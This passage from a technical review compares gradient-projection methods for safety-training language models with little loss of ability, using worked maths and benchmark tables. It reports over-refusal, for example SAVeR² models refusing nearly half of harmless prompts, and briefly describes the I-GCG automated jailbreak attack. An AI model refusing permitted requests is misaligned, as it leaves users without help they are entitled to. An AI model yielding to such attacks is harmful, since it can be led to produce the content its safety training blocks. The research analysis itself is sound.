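NSPO made Qwen safer with about as little loss of ability as any result in this literature. With BFPO, the competing method that best preserved ability, Qwen still gave harmful answers to 11.33% of HarmBench requests and 34.31% of SORRY-Bench requests. W-DOOR was slightly safer than NSPO on SORRY-Bench but badly damaged Qwen's mathematical ability.

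Some of this advantage may come from reinforcement learning, since most of the other methods train on fixed answers. The reference set also shares sources with some of the tests. Its mathematics examples come from GSM8K, and its common-sense examples come from the project that supplied AlpacaEval's questions. But scores on MATH and MMLU also held up, so the protection evidently extended beyond the reference data.

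The only clear loss was in Llama's AlpacaEval score, which fell by 2.9 points, about two and a half times the combined error that Niu and colleagues report. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model from 2023. The original model had already won more than 96% of these comparisons, so AlpacaEval was a poor test of finer changes in quality.

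Over-refusal could explain part of this fall. The paper reports no over-refusal scores, though its appendix includes the instructions for grading OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

### How much general data to use

More reference examples should make the null space smaller, because they use more directions. Niu and colleagues report that going from about 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more ability and made the model less safe. Averaging the individual scores in their appendix gives a less tidy result for Qwen:

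| Reference examples | Harmful answers, six tests | General ability, seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 | 4.5 | 59.2 |

The expected change appears only between the first two rows, where most of the gain in ability comes from one set of olympiad problems. Raising the eigenvalue threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, also had the predicted effect, but the average rate of harmful answers fell only from 4.7% to 4.2% and general ability only from 59.3% to 59.1%.

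Runs with apparently identical settings differed by more than this. Qwen's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench is 19.5% in the main results and 23.9% in the experiment on reference data. The geometry makes the trade-off plausible, but these experiments are too noisy to measure it.

The kind of reference data hardly mattered either. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with coding examples alone and 82.9% with mathematics examples alone. OGPSA, by contrast, lost much of its protection when the reference data covered the wrong skill. One possible reason is that code and mathematics use many of the same directions inside a layer, even when their gradients differ. Another is that this training did little damage to Qwen's mathematical ability even without projection. Scores for each test without projection would help decide between these explanations.

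### Correcting the gradient only when there is a conflict

SAVeR² starts with a short round of supervised training on 100 safety examples, then uses GRPO with several kinds of reward. GPT-4o scores answers to harmful requests on whether the model's reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice. For mathematics and coding problems, the reward comes from checking the answer or running the program. The training set leaves out prompts the model already handles well.

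Each step has a safety gradient *s* and a reasoning gradient *r*. SAVeR² computes the corrected gradient *g* that is closest to *s* among those satisfying *g*·*r* ≥ 0. To first order, a safety step along *g* can't raise the reasoning loss.

If *s*·*r* is already zero or positive, *s* itself is the answer. Suppose instead that it's negative. The closest allowed gradient must then lie on the boundary, where *g*·*r* = 0. The change from *s* to *g* should also run entirely along *r*, because any sideways part would make the change longer without reducing the conflict. So *g* = *s* + λ*r* for some number λ, and the boundary condition gives

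*s*·*r* + λ(*r*·*r*) = 0, so λ = −(*s*·*r*) / (*r*·*r*)

One formula covers both cases:

*g* = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / *r*·*r*) × *r*

This is the one-sided projection that Chaudhry and colleagues used for image classifiers. The model's parameters then move in the opposite direction to *g* + β*r*, where β sets the weight of the reasoning training.

Projection would remove much of the safety gradient if the conflict were strong, so SAVeR² adds a selection step. The model attempts a pool of reasoning problems, the trainer measures how strongly each one conflicts with the safety gradient, and only the least conflicting problems go into *r*.

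This selection weakens the protection. Suppose four problems have inner products of −5, −3, 1 and 3 with the safety gradient. Their average is −1, so the safety step would harm reasoning overall. If the trainer discards the first two, which the safety step would harm most, the average of the remaining two is 2, so the formula detects no conflict and leaves the safety gradient uncorrected.

### The bound on the remaining tax

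The correction removes only the first-order harm. The SAVeR² team also derive a limit on what remains. They assume that the reasoning loss curves no more sharply than some constant *L*, which means that a step can raise the loss by at most

(gradient · step) + (*L* / 2) × (length of step)²

The first term is never positive, because neither *g* nor β*r* opposes *r*. Adding up the second term over the whole of training gives

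reasoning tax ≤ (*L* / 2) × sum over steps of η² × (length of *g* + β*r*)²

where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps would halve the limit, if the gradients stayed about the same length.

In the toy model from the first section, the mathematics loss is *a*², so *L* is 2. The corrected safety gradient is (0, −4) and the mathematics gradient is (2, 0). With β at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the upper bound on the increase in mathematics loss in one step is 0.2. The loss falls by 0.36 because the same step also trains on mathematics, so the bound holds but is very loose.

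Nobody has measured *L* for a real model, so the bound doesn't give the number of points lost. The proof takes *r* to be the gradient of the full reasoning loss, but the algorithm computes *r* from only the least conflicting problems, so the theorem doesn't cover SAVeR² as the team ran it. The printed pseudocode also differs from the theorem by leaving β*r* out of the final update.

### How the two methods' choices differ

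| | NSPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for general ability | Layer inputs from 1,000 examples | Gradient on current reasoning problems |
| Time of calculation | Once, before training | Every step |
| Safety gradients corrected | All | Only conflicting ones |
| General data in the training | None | Mathematics, coding and other subjects |
| KL penalty | Dropped | Kept, with a weight of 0.001 or 0.01 |

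NSPO preserves the model's behaviour on its reference examples, including its mistakes. SAVeR² uses one-sided projection, which keeps safety updates that also help reasoning, but it relies on noisy samples to detect conflicts.

That noise could matter a good deal because SAVeR² samples only four answers to each prompt. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, argue that removing the whole conflicting part of a noisy gradient discards useful learning. They instead vary how much they remove according to how reliable each gradient appears. In reasoning training, with the KL penalty's gradient as the protected direction, they found persistent conflict in the middle and later MLP layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. NSPO avoids part of this problem because its protected directions come from layer inputs rather than sampled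 rewards.

NSPO also needs less compute than SAVeR². *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods that compute reference gradients at every step often need two to three times as much compute as ordinary training. SAVeR² offsets some of this because it trains on reasoning problems anyway, but it also generates answers to problems that it then discards. Its team describe the overhead as marginal but give no timings.

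### Whether SAVeR² eliminates the tax

The SAVeR² abstract describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The main results for two of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, in percentages, come close to supporting this on average:

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before | 56.67 | 92.80 | 39.76 | 89.63 | 48.62 | 65.50 |
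| 7B after | 56.67 | 93.06 | 33.73 | 90.24 | 50.41 | 64.82 |
| 14B before | 66.67 | 94.00 | 50.00 | 88.41 | 67.65 | 73.35 |
| 14B after | 70.00 | 93.20 | 51.20 | 90.24 | 64.55 | 73.84 |

The average fell by 0.7 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.5 for the larger. On GDPval and ProfBench, two tests of professional work, the smaller model's scores fell by less than half a point.

The largest single loss is the smaller model's 6 points on LiveCodeBench. That test has 166 problems, so the model went from 66 solved to 56. The drop could be chance, since it is a little over one standard error if the scores are treated as independent. The larger model's 3-point loss on MMLU is less likely to be chance, since it is more than five standard errors if the team used the full test of about 14,000 questions.

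These averages can also hide a loss, because the models trained on mathematics and coding problems at the same time. The team's ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model gives a better estimate of what projection contributed:

| 7B model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Safety of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.80 | 39.76 | 31.69 |
| Without the reasoning-preserving step | 90.60 | 32.53 | 68.66 |
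| Full method | 93.06 | 33.73 | 78.01 |

On MATH500, the step recovered all 2.2 points lost. On LiveCodeBench, it recovered 1.2 of the 7.2 points lost, or two problems. Neither improvement is statistically significant by the rough test for independent scores. The MATH500 score of 93.06% is also slightly odd, because one attempt at each of 500 problems can't produce it.

The last column shows scores on Beyond Safe Answers, which tests whether a model's reasoning handles a risk properly as well as whether its final answer is safe. Projection raised this score by more than 9 points, much more than it raised the mathematics or coding scores. OGPSA also improved Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks under DPO, so this is another case in which restricting the safety gradient seems to have made a model safer. The SAVeR² team don't explain why projection had this effect.

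### The 671-billion-parameter run

The team also applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, training it on about 15,000 examples for 500 steps with 1,024 Ascend chips. On Beyond Safe Answers, the share of its final answers that were safe rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

The only general test they report for this model is MMLU, where the score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. On the full test, that drop would be about three standard errors, so it is small but probably real. They report no results for mathematics or coding, which the projection was meant to protect.

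The team also did no run without projection at this size, so the experiment shows that the method can run on a very large model, but not that projection kept the loss small. The team believe this was the first safety training of a reasoning model this large, although DeepSeek's own training of R1 had included a stage meant to make it harmless.

### The cost in false refusals

The same 7-billion-parameter model became far more likely to refuse harmless requests. The table gives the percentage refused on three sets of harmless prompts, then the average safety score on two sets of harmful ones.

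| Model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refused | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SAVeR² | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with benign data | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.33 | 96.05 |

For the last row, the team added harmless prompts from FalseReject that look harmful, and rewarded the model for concluding that it should answer them. This more than halved the false refusals but lowered safety by 3 points. The false refusal rate was still almost five times as high as before training, and the model still refused 39% of new prompts from FalseReject.

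The safety scores in the second row match those in the main results, so those results evidently come from the version that refused nearly half of these harmless prompts. The paper gives no mathematics or coding scores for the version with benign data, so a developer can't tell whether one model can have both the low tax and the lower refusal rate.

There was no reason to expect projection to prevent these refusals, because the protected gradient came from mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, which hardly ever resemble a harmful request. If over-refusal counts as part of the alignment tax, as it would for a user, it is very hard to say that SAVeR² eliminated the tax.

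### Related methods from 2026

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) use projection to reduce over-refusal, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They found that the gradients from harmful requests in Llama-2-7B-Chat concentrate in a few directions. These gradients were more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless request that looks harmful than to the gradient for answering it. A training step that teaches the model to refuse a request for bomb instructions can therefore also teach it to refuse a question about killing a Python process.

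Their method, GOAL, removes the refusal directions from the gradients of the harmless lookalikes and leaves the gradients of the harmful requests unchanged. They report less over-refusal with no loss of safety. But the harmful gradients still push lookalikes towards refusal just as strongly, so the projection doesn't remove the cause they identified. GOAL also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, which may account for much of the improvement.

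*Fora* (2026) builds its protected directions from layer inputs, much as NSPO does, but uses them in ordinary fine-tuning and fixes the number of directions instead of setting a threshold. *DNAlign* (2026) adds control signals inside the model instead of changing its weights. These signals steer the model away from harmful answers, and *DNAlign* projects them away from directions that neutral prompts use.

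Better-targeted penalties are also an alternative to projection. *CFA* (2026), which deals with models that handle images and text, penalises changes in the model's output on a fixed set of inputs during GRPO, on the grounds that forgetting depends on how much behaviour changes, not how far the parameters move. NSPO's results are consistent with this, since Niu and colleagues' plots show larger parameter shifts under NSPO than under plain GRPO.

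The most relevant competing method for safety training is Beacon (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*). It applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, so the penalty no longer discourages refusals of harmful ones. It also shows the model a safe answer when all of the model's own answers are unsafe, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group has the same score. If a model answers a request safely 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of containing both safe and unsafe answers.

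On the 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1, plain GRPO lowered average reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 63.3% and raised false refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%. With Beacon, accuracy was 67.9% and false refusals stayed at 0.4%, while harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 54.0% to 0.6%. Harmful answers fell less on HarmBench, from 52.3% to 20.9%, which is slightly worse than the 18.8% under plain GRPO. Nobody has yet run Beacon, NSPO and SAVeR² on the same model with the same safety data.

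## Where projection fails and what it gives up

OGPSA's guarantee covers only the loss on the reference data, and only for one very small step along the projected gradient. Real training takes many larger steps, usually passes each gradient through an optimiser first, and has to preserve abilities that no reference set fully represents. Each of these differences can bring back part of the alignment tax. Projection also blocks some of the changes that safety training needs.

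### Curvature

A gradient measures the slope of a loss at one point but not its curvature. Suppose the reference loss is 25*x*² and the model is at the minimum, *x* = 0. The gradient there is zero, so projection removes nothing from the safety update. If safety training then moves *x* to 0.1, the reference loss rises by 0.25.

A reference gradient that isn't zero overall can still be zero along a direction in which a step raises the loss. If the reference loss is 25*x*² + *y*, its gradient at the origin is (0, 1). With a safety gradient of (−1, −3) and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step from the origin raises the reference loss by 0.55. Projection removes the movement in *y* but not in *x*, so the loss still rises by 0.25.

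Language models are rarely at an exact minimum, but OGPSA averages the gradients of 200 examples, and these gradients can cancel. For example, if two examples have losses (*x* − 1)² and (*x* + 1)², their gradients at *x* = 0 are −2 and 2, which average to zero even though both losses depend on *x*. OGPSA also scales its first reference gradient to a length of about 1, however small it was, so near a minimum it may protect a direction that is mostly sampling noise.

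When curvature is a problem in practice, the reference loss rises even though the updates are perpendicular to the reference gradient. Smaller steps help mainly when the developer also refreshes the directions. With fixed directions, two steps of 0.05 reach the same point as one step of 0.1 and raise the loss by the same amount. But the first step increases the gradient of 25*x*² from 0 to 2.5, so a projection refreshed after that step would block the second.

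Methods that protect a layer's outputs are less affected by this problem. The loss 25*x*² could come from a layer with one weight, *x*, which receives an input of 5 and should output 0. The loss gradient is zero at *x* = 0, but the output still changes by 5 for every unit change in *x*. Orthogonal gradient descent would therefore protect *x*, because it stores gradients of the output. NSPO would too, because it records the input and blocks weight changes that would alter the layer's output for that input.

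That advantage doesn't settle which method works best. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with gradient projection memory, which also protects layer inputs, in supervised training of Qwen. Gradient projection memory raised the IFEval score from 57.3% to 61.9%, close to OGPSA's 63.0%. But it recovered almost none of the loss on SimpleQA, where it scored 1.1% and OGPSA scored 3.6%. Its jailbreak resistance was 86.7%, compared with 87.4% for OGPSA.

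Another option is to penalise parameter changes according to curvature, as EWC does. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty for the reverse problem, protecting safety while a LoRA update teaches a new task. In its two-parameter example, the Fisher information is 9 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Changing the first by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09, while the same change to the second adds 0.01. The penalty works even at a minimum, because Fisher information averages squared gradients, which can't cancel out.

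Das and colleagues report up to 50% less erosion of safety, with no loss on the new task. However, they define the Fisher information using the new task's loss, so it identifies the directions that matter to that task, which may not be the ones that matter to safety. They did find that even small movements along the most sensitive directions made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. To reduce the alignment tax this way, a developer should calculate the Fisher information on the reference set.

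### The optimiser

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, and Adam's rescaling of the gradient can undo the projection. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so parameters with small gradients still move.

In an earlier example, the reference gradient was (1, 1), and projection turned a safety gradient of (1, −3) into (2, −2). If Adam multiplies the first entry by 1/4 and the second by 1, the result is (0.5, −2). Its inner product with (1, 1) is −1.5, so with a learning rate of η the step raises the reference loss by about 1.5η. Without projection the rise would be 2.75η, so projection still removes some of the harm, but no longer all of it.

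The same problem can affect NSPO. In the NSPO example, one row of the projected gradient was (4, −2), which is perpendicular to the recorded input (1, 2). Adam's first step reduces each entry to roughly its sign, which gives (1, −1). The inner product with (1, 2) is then −1 instead of 0, so the update changes the layer's output on the general examples.

Adam also uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. At the usual setting of 0.9, gradients from before the last refresh still make up 59% of that average five steps later. OGPSA refreshes every five steps in DPO, so with this setting most of each update would come from gradients projected away from out-of-date directions.

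The published mathematics doesn't cover this. The pseudocode for OGPSA projects the gradient and then takes a plain step, and Niu and colleagues derive NSPO's guarantee for plain steps too. Both papers' training details list a learning rate and weight decay but no optimiser. Sun and colleagues built their code on LLaMA-Factory and Niu and colleagues built theirs on verl, both general training toolkits normally used with some version of Adam. Anyone reusing the code has reason to check what the optimiser does to the projected gradient before updating the weights.

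Projecting Adam's finished step instead of the gradient avoids this problem but can make the model less safe. For example, with the same reference gradient, (1, 1), and the same rescaling, Adam turns a safety gradient of (3, 1) into (0.75, 1). Removing the overlap with the reference gradient leaves (−0.125, 0.125). Its inner product with the safety gradient is −0.25, so the step would raise the safety loss.

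Projecting both before and after Adam avoids this. The first projection gives (1, −1), Adam turns that into (0.25, −1), and the second projection gives (0.625, −0.625). This step's inner product with the safety gradient is 1.25, so the safety loss falls. Without momentum, a small step computed this way cannot raise the safety loss, because Adam's scaling factors are all positive. With momentum, this is no longer guaranteed, so a developer might reduce momentum or reset it at each refresh.

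Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also move the weights along the protected directions. This is probably harmless here. Sun and colleagues set it to zero, and at Niu and colleagues' settings the usual version would shrink each weight by one part in 100 million per step.

### Drift

Protected directions are measurements made at one point in parameter space, and training moves the model away from that point. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* analyses a version of this problem for the reverse case, in which ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety. Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions, and a random update to billions of parameters would hardly touch them. Yet training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. The paper explains this with three conditions:

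- Safe behaviour is very sensitive to changes in a few directions, as measured by Fisher information, and almost insensitive to changes in the rest.
- At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- As the model moves, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them.

A model with two parameters, both starting at 0, can meet all three. Let the safety loss be 25*x*², so that only *x* is sensitive, and let the fine-tuning loss be −*y*(1 + *x*). The fine-tuning gradient starts as (0, −1), with no *x* component, so training first increases *y*. Once *y* is positive, increasing *x* also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training increases *x* too. After a short training time *t*, *y* is about *t* and *x* is about *t*²/2. The safety loss is roughly 0.0006 at *t* = 0.1 and 0.01 at *t* = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies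 the safety loss by 16.

The paper proves that under these conditions movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as *t*² early in training, provided the initial overlap is small enough. It then concludes that the loss of safety grows as *t*⁴. This second step has a gap, because the bound on the safety loss allows an error that grows as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ for small *t*. The *t*² result doesn't depend on this step.

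The researchers tested a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. To check the first condition, they estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers, compressing each block of weights to 4,096 numbers. A few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, and an AI judge scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

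With full fine-tuning, Llama's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 school mathematics problems and to 3.65 after bad medical advice. Qwen's rose from 1.24 to 3.42 after the mathematics problems. With one exception, the datasets that did the most damage also moved the weights further along the sensitive directions. This pattern did not hold for LoRA. Two of the harmless datasets left Llama's score at 1.10 under LoRA, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the damage is inevitable.

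The researchers' evidence that orthogonality breaks down is a proof rather than a measurement. They calculated the overlap from the finished weight changes, so they didn't observe a perpendicular gradient turning during training. They also didn't test any projection method or measure the third condition, which they think would take too much computation.

If the argument applies to the alignment tax, which is an inference, safety training could start perpendicular to the directions that mathematics depends on and then drift into them. The theorem covers training that is perpendicular only at the start, whereas OGPSA and NSPO project at every step. In the example above, removing the *x* part of every step would hold *x* at 0 and prevent the damage.

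Constant projection can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training. Suppose the mathematics loss is 25(*x* − *y*²)². At the origin it is sensitive only to *x*, so a method that measures sensitivity there would block changes to *x* but allow changes to *y*. Moving *y* to 0.2 raises the loss to 0.04, and moving it to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.64, even though *x* stays at 0 as the original constraint requires. This fits the finding that OGPSA gave almost no protection when it never updated its directions.

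The available remedy is refreshing, which may not be needed equally across the whole model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning concentrates curvature in the later MLP layers. The model's internal representation of a harmful request survives, but it no longer reliably leads to a refusal. If safety training disturbs general abilities in a similarly local way, which nobody seems to have tested, a developer could save time by refreshing the other layers less often.

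### Coverage

Projection protects only the abilities that the reference set represents, and it can harm others that an ordinary safety step would not affect. Suppose the safety gradient is (−1, 0), the mathematics gradient is (1, 1) and the translation gradient is (0, −1). An ordinary safety step harms mathematics but does not affect translation. If the reference set contains only mathematics, projection changes the safety gradient to (−0.5, 0.5). The new step no longer harms mathematics, but it raises the translation loss by 0.5η.

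Sun and colleagues may have seen this on MMLU, which their reference data don't directly cover. In supervised training, Qwen scored 73.3% when they never refreshed the directions and 71.4% when they refreshed them every 5 steps, slightly below the 72.0% from training without projection. In DPO, the score fell steadily as they refreshed more often, from 74.9% with no refreshing to 72.4% with refreshing every 2 steps. These are single runs and the differences are small, but stronger protection for the chosen abilities may have reduced the model's general knowledge.

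The reference set can also protect behaviour that safety training is supposed to change. General instruction data may contain answers that the new safety policy forbids. The gradient from those answers points partly towards compliance, and projection removes the part of the safety gradient that would reduce it. If the safety gradient is (2, 1) and compliance depends only on the first parameter, projection leaves (0, 1), and the model stays as compliant as before.

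Sun and colleagues' experiment with a mathematics-only reference set gives some support for this. After supervised training, Qwen refused 57.6% of WildChat's toxic requests when the reference set was the usual helpfulness and truthfulness data, and 66.2% when it was school mathematics problems. Without projection, it refused 64.2%. Helpful instructions may not be the cause, though, because the truthfulness data alone lowered jailbreak resistance and the helpfulness data alone did not.

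A developer can reduce both problems by building the reference set from the list of abilities that matter and removing every example that the safety policy covers. The list will never be complete, so the developer should keep some abilities out of the reference set and use them only as tests. A cleaner reference set can't fully separate safety from usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, and concluded that defences based on separate subspaces face fundamental limits.

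### Room to learn

Safety training cannot change the model along a protected direction. OGPSA protects two directions out of billions, so their number hardly matters. The share of safety progress lost to full projection is the share of the safety gradient that lies along those directions.

NSPO can block updates along a much larger share of each layer's input directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and the general examples use 3,000 directions, which leaves 1,096 free. If a later stage of training adds 800 directions to the protected set, 296 remain. A gradient spread evenly over all input directions would then keep only 7% of its squared length and, to first order, of its safety progress. Raising the learning rate to compensate would increase the damage from curvature.

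The free directions must also help distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Ponkshe and colleagues found that prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations. If a harmful request produces nearly the same layer inputs as ordinary requests, the free directions may do little to separate the two.

How soon a language model would run out of room is unknown, because the projection experiments on safety stop at one or two stages. Niu and colleagues report that models became less safe as the reference set grew, which they attribute to the smaller null space. OGPSA avoids the build-up by recalculating the same two directions in each stage. But it then doesn't protect the refusals that the model learned in the previous stage, unless the developer adds safety examples to the reference set.

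If projection leaves too few directions free for fine-tuning, a developer can raise the eigenvalue threshold or merge similar reference sets into one direction. One-sided projection also helps because it blocks only updates that move the harmful way along a direction. Replay avoids the problem because it doesn't block any directions.

### A working routine

A developer can't tell from a falling benchmark score which of these problems caused it, and so needs several measurements during training. The most useful one compares the predicted and actual changes in the reference loss over the last ten or so updates. The prediction is the inner product of a reference gradient and the actual change in the weights over those updates. The gradient should be computed at the weights before those updates, on examples that the projection didn't use, since the weight change may have zero overlap with the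 stored directions by construction. The developer measures the actual change in loss on the same examples. If the prediction is 0 and the loss rose by 0.25, curvature is the likely cause.

The predicted change is easier to interpret than the cosine similarity, but it is still only a statement about a loss. Huang and colleagues, in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that accounts based on gradient geometry don't connect changes in parameters to changes in what the model outputs. The log should therefore include behaviour at regular checkpoints:

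- scores on abilities outside the reference set, with declined answers counted separately;
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful;
- refusals of harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing, including jailbreaks and other languages.

A model can learn to refuse the wording of its training examples without learning much more, so it matters how it handles unfamiliar phrasing. Sun and colleagues tested this with I-GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. After supervised training, the attack succeeded on 32% of requests without projection and 26% with it. After DPO, it succeeded on 54% without projection and 24% with it. Projection evidently did not make the models more vulnerable to this attack, although Llama became less resistant to two other kinds of jailbreak.

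The combination of measurements suggests what to change first:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The projected gradient is perpendicular to the stored directions, but the weight change isn't | Optimiser | Project the optimiser's step as well as the gradient |
| The weight change is perpendicular to the stored directions, but not to fresh reference gradients | Drift or a noisy estimate | Refresh more often, then use more reference examples |
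| The predicted change in reference loss is near zero, but the loss rises | Curvature | Lower the learning rate |
| The reference loss is steady, but another ability declines | Coverage | Add examples of that ability |
| Projection removes most of the safety gradient, and safety barely improves | Too little room, or protected compliance | Check the reference set for forbidden answers, then protect fewer directions |
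| The model refuses harmless requests | Safety data | Add harmless lookalikes with proper answers |
| The model refuses plain harmful requests but not rephrased ones | Safety data | Add more varied harmful requests |

Developers should change one setting at a time and compare results at the same level of safety. Once an ability is added to the reference set, it is no longer a fair test of coverage, so the developer needs to hold out another. Adjusting the projection is unlikely to solve the last two problems in the table, which require better safety data.

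Before setting up projection, a developer should run ordinary safety training with a low learning rate, and then with LoRA. If either reaches the safety target and the error bars rule out a meaningful loss of ability, projection has nothing to recover. When the list of abilities to protect is long, replay is the better choice for a developer who has the resources for it. If the model does worse at mathematics because it now reasons in only one sentence, the developer should rewrite the safety examples first.
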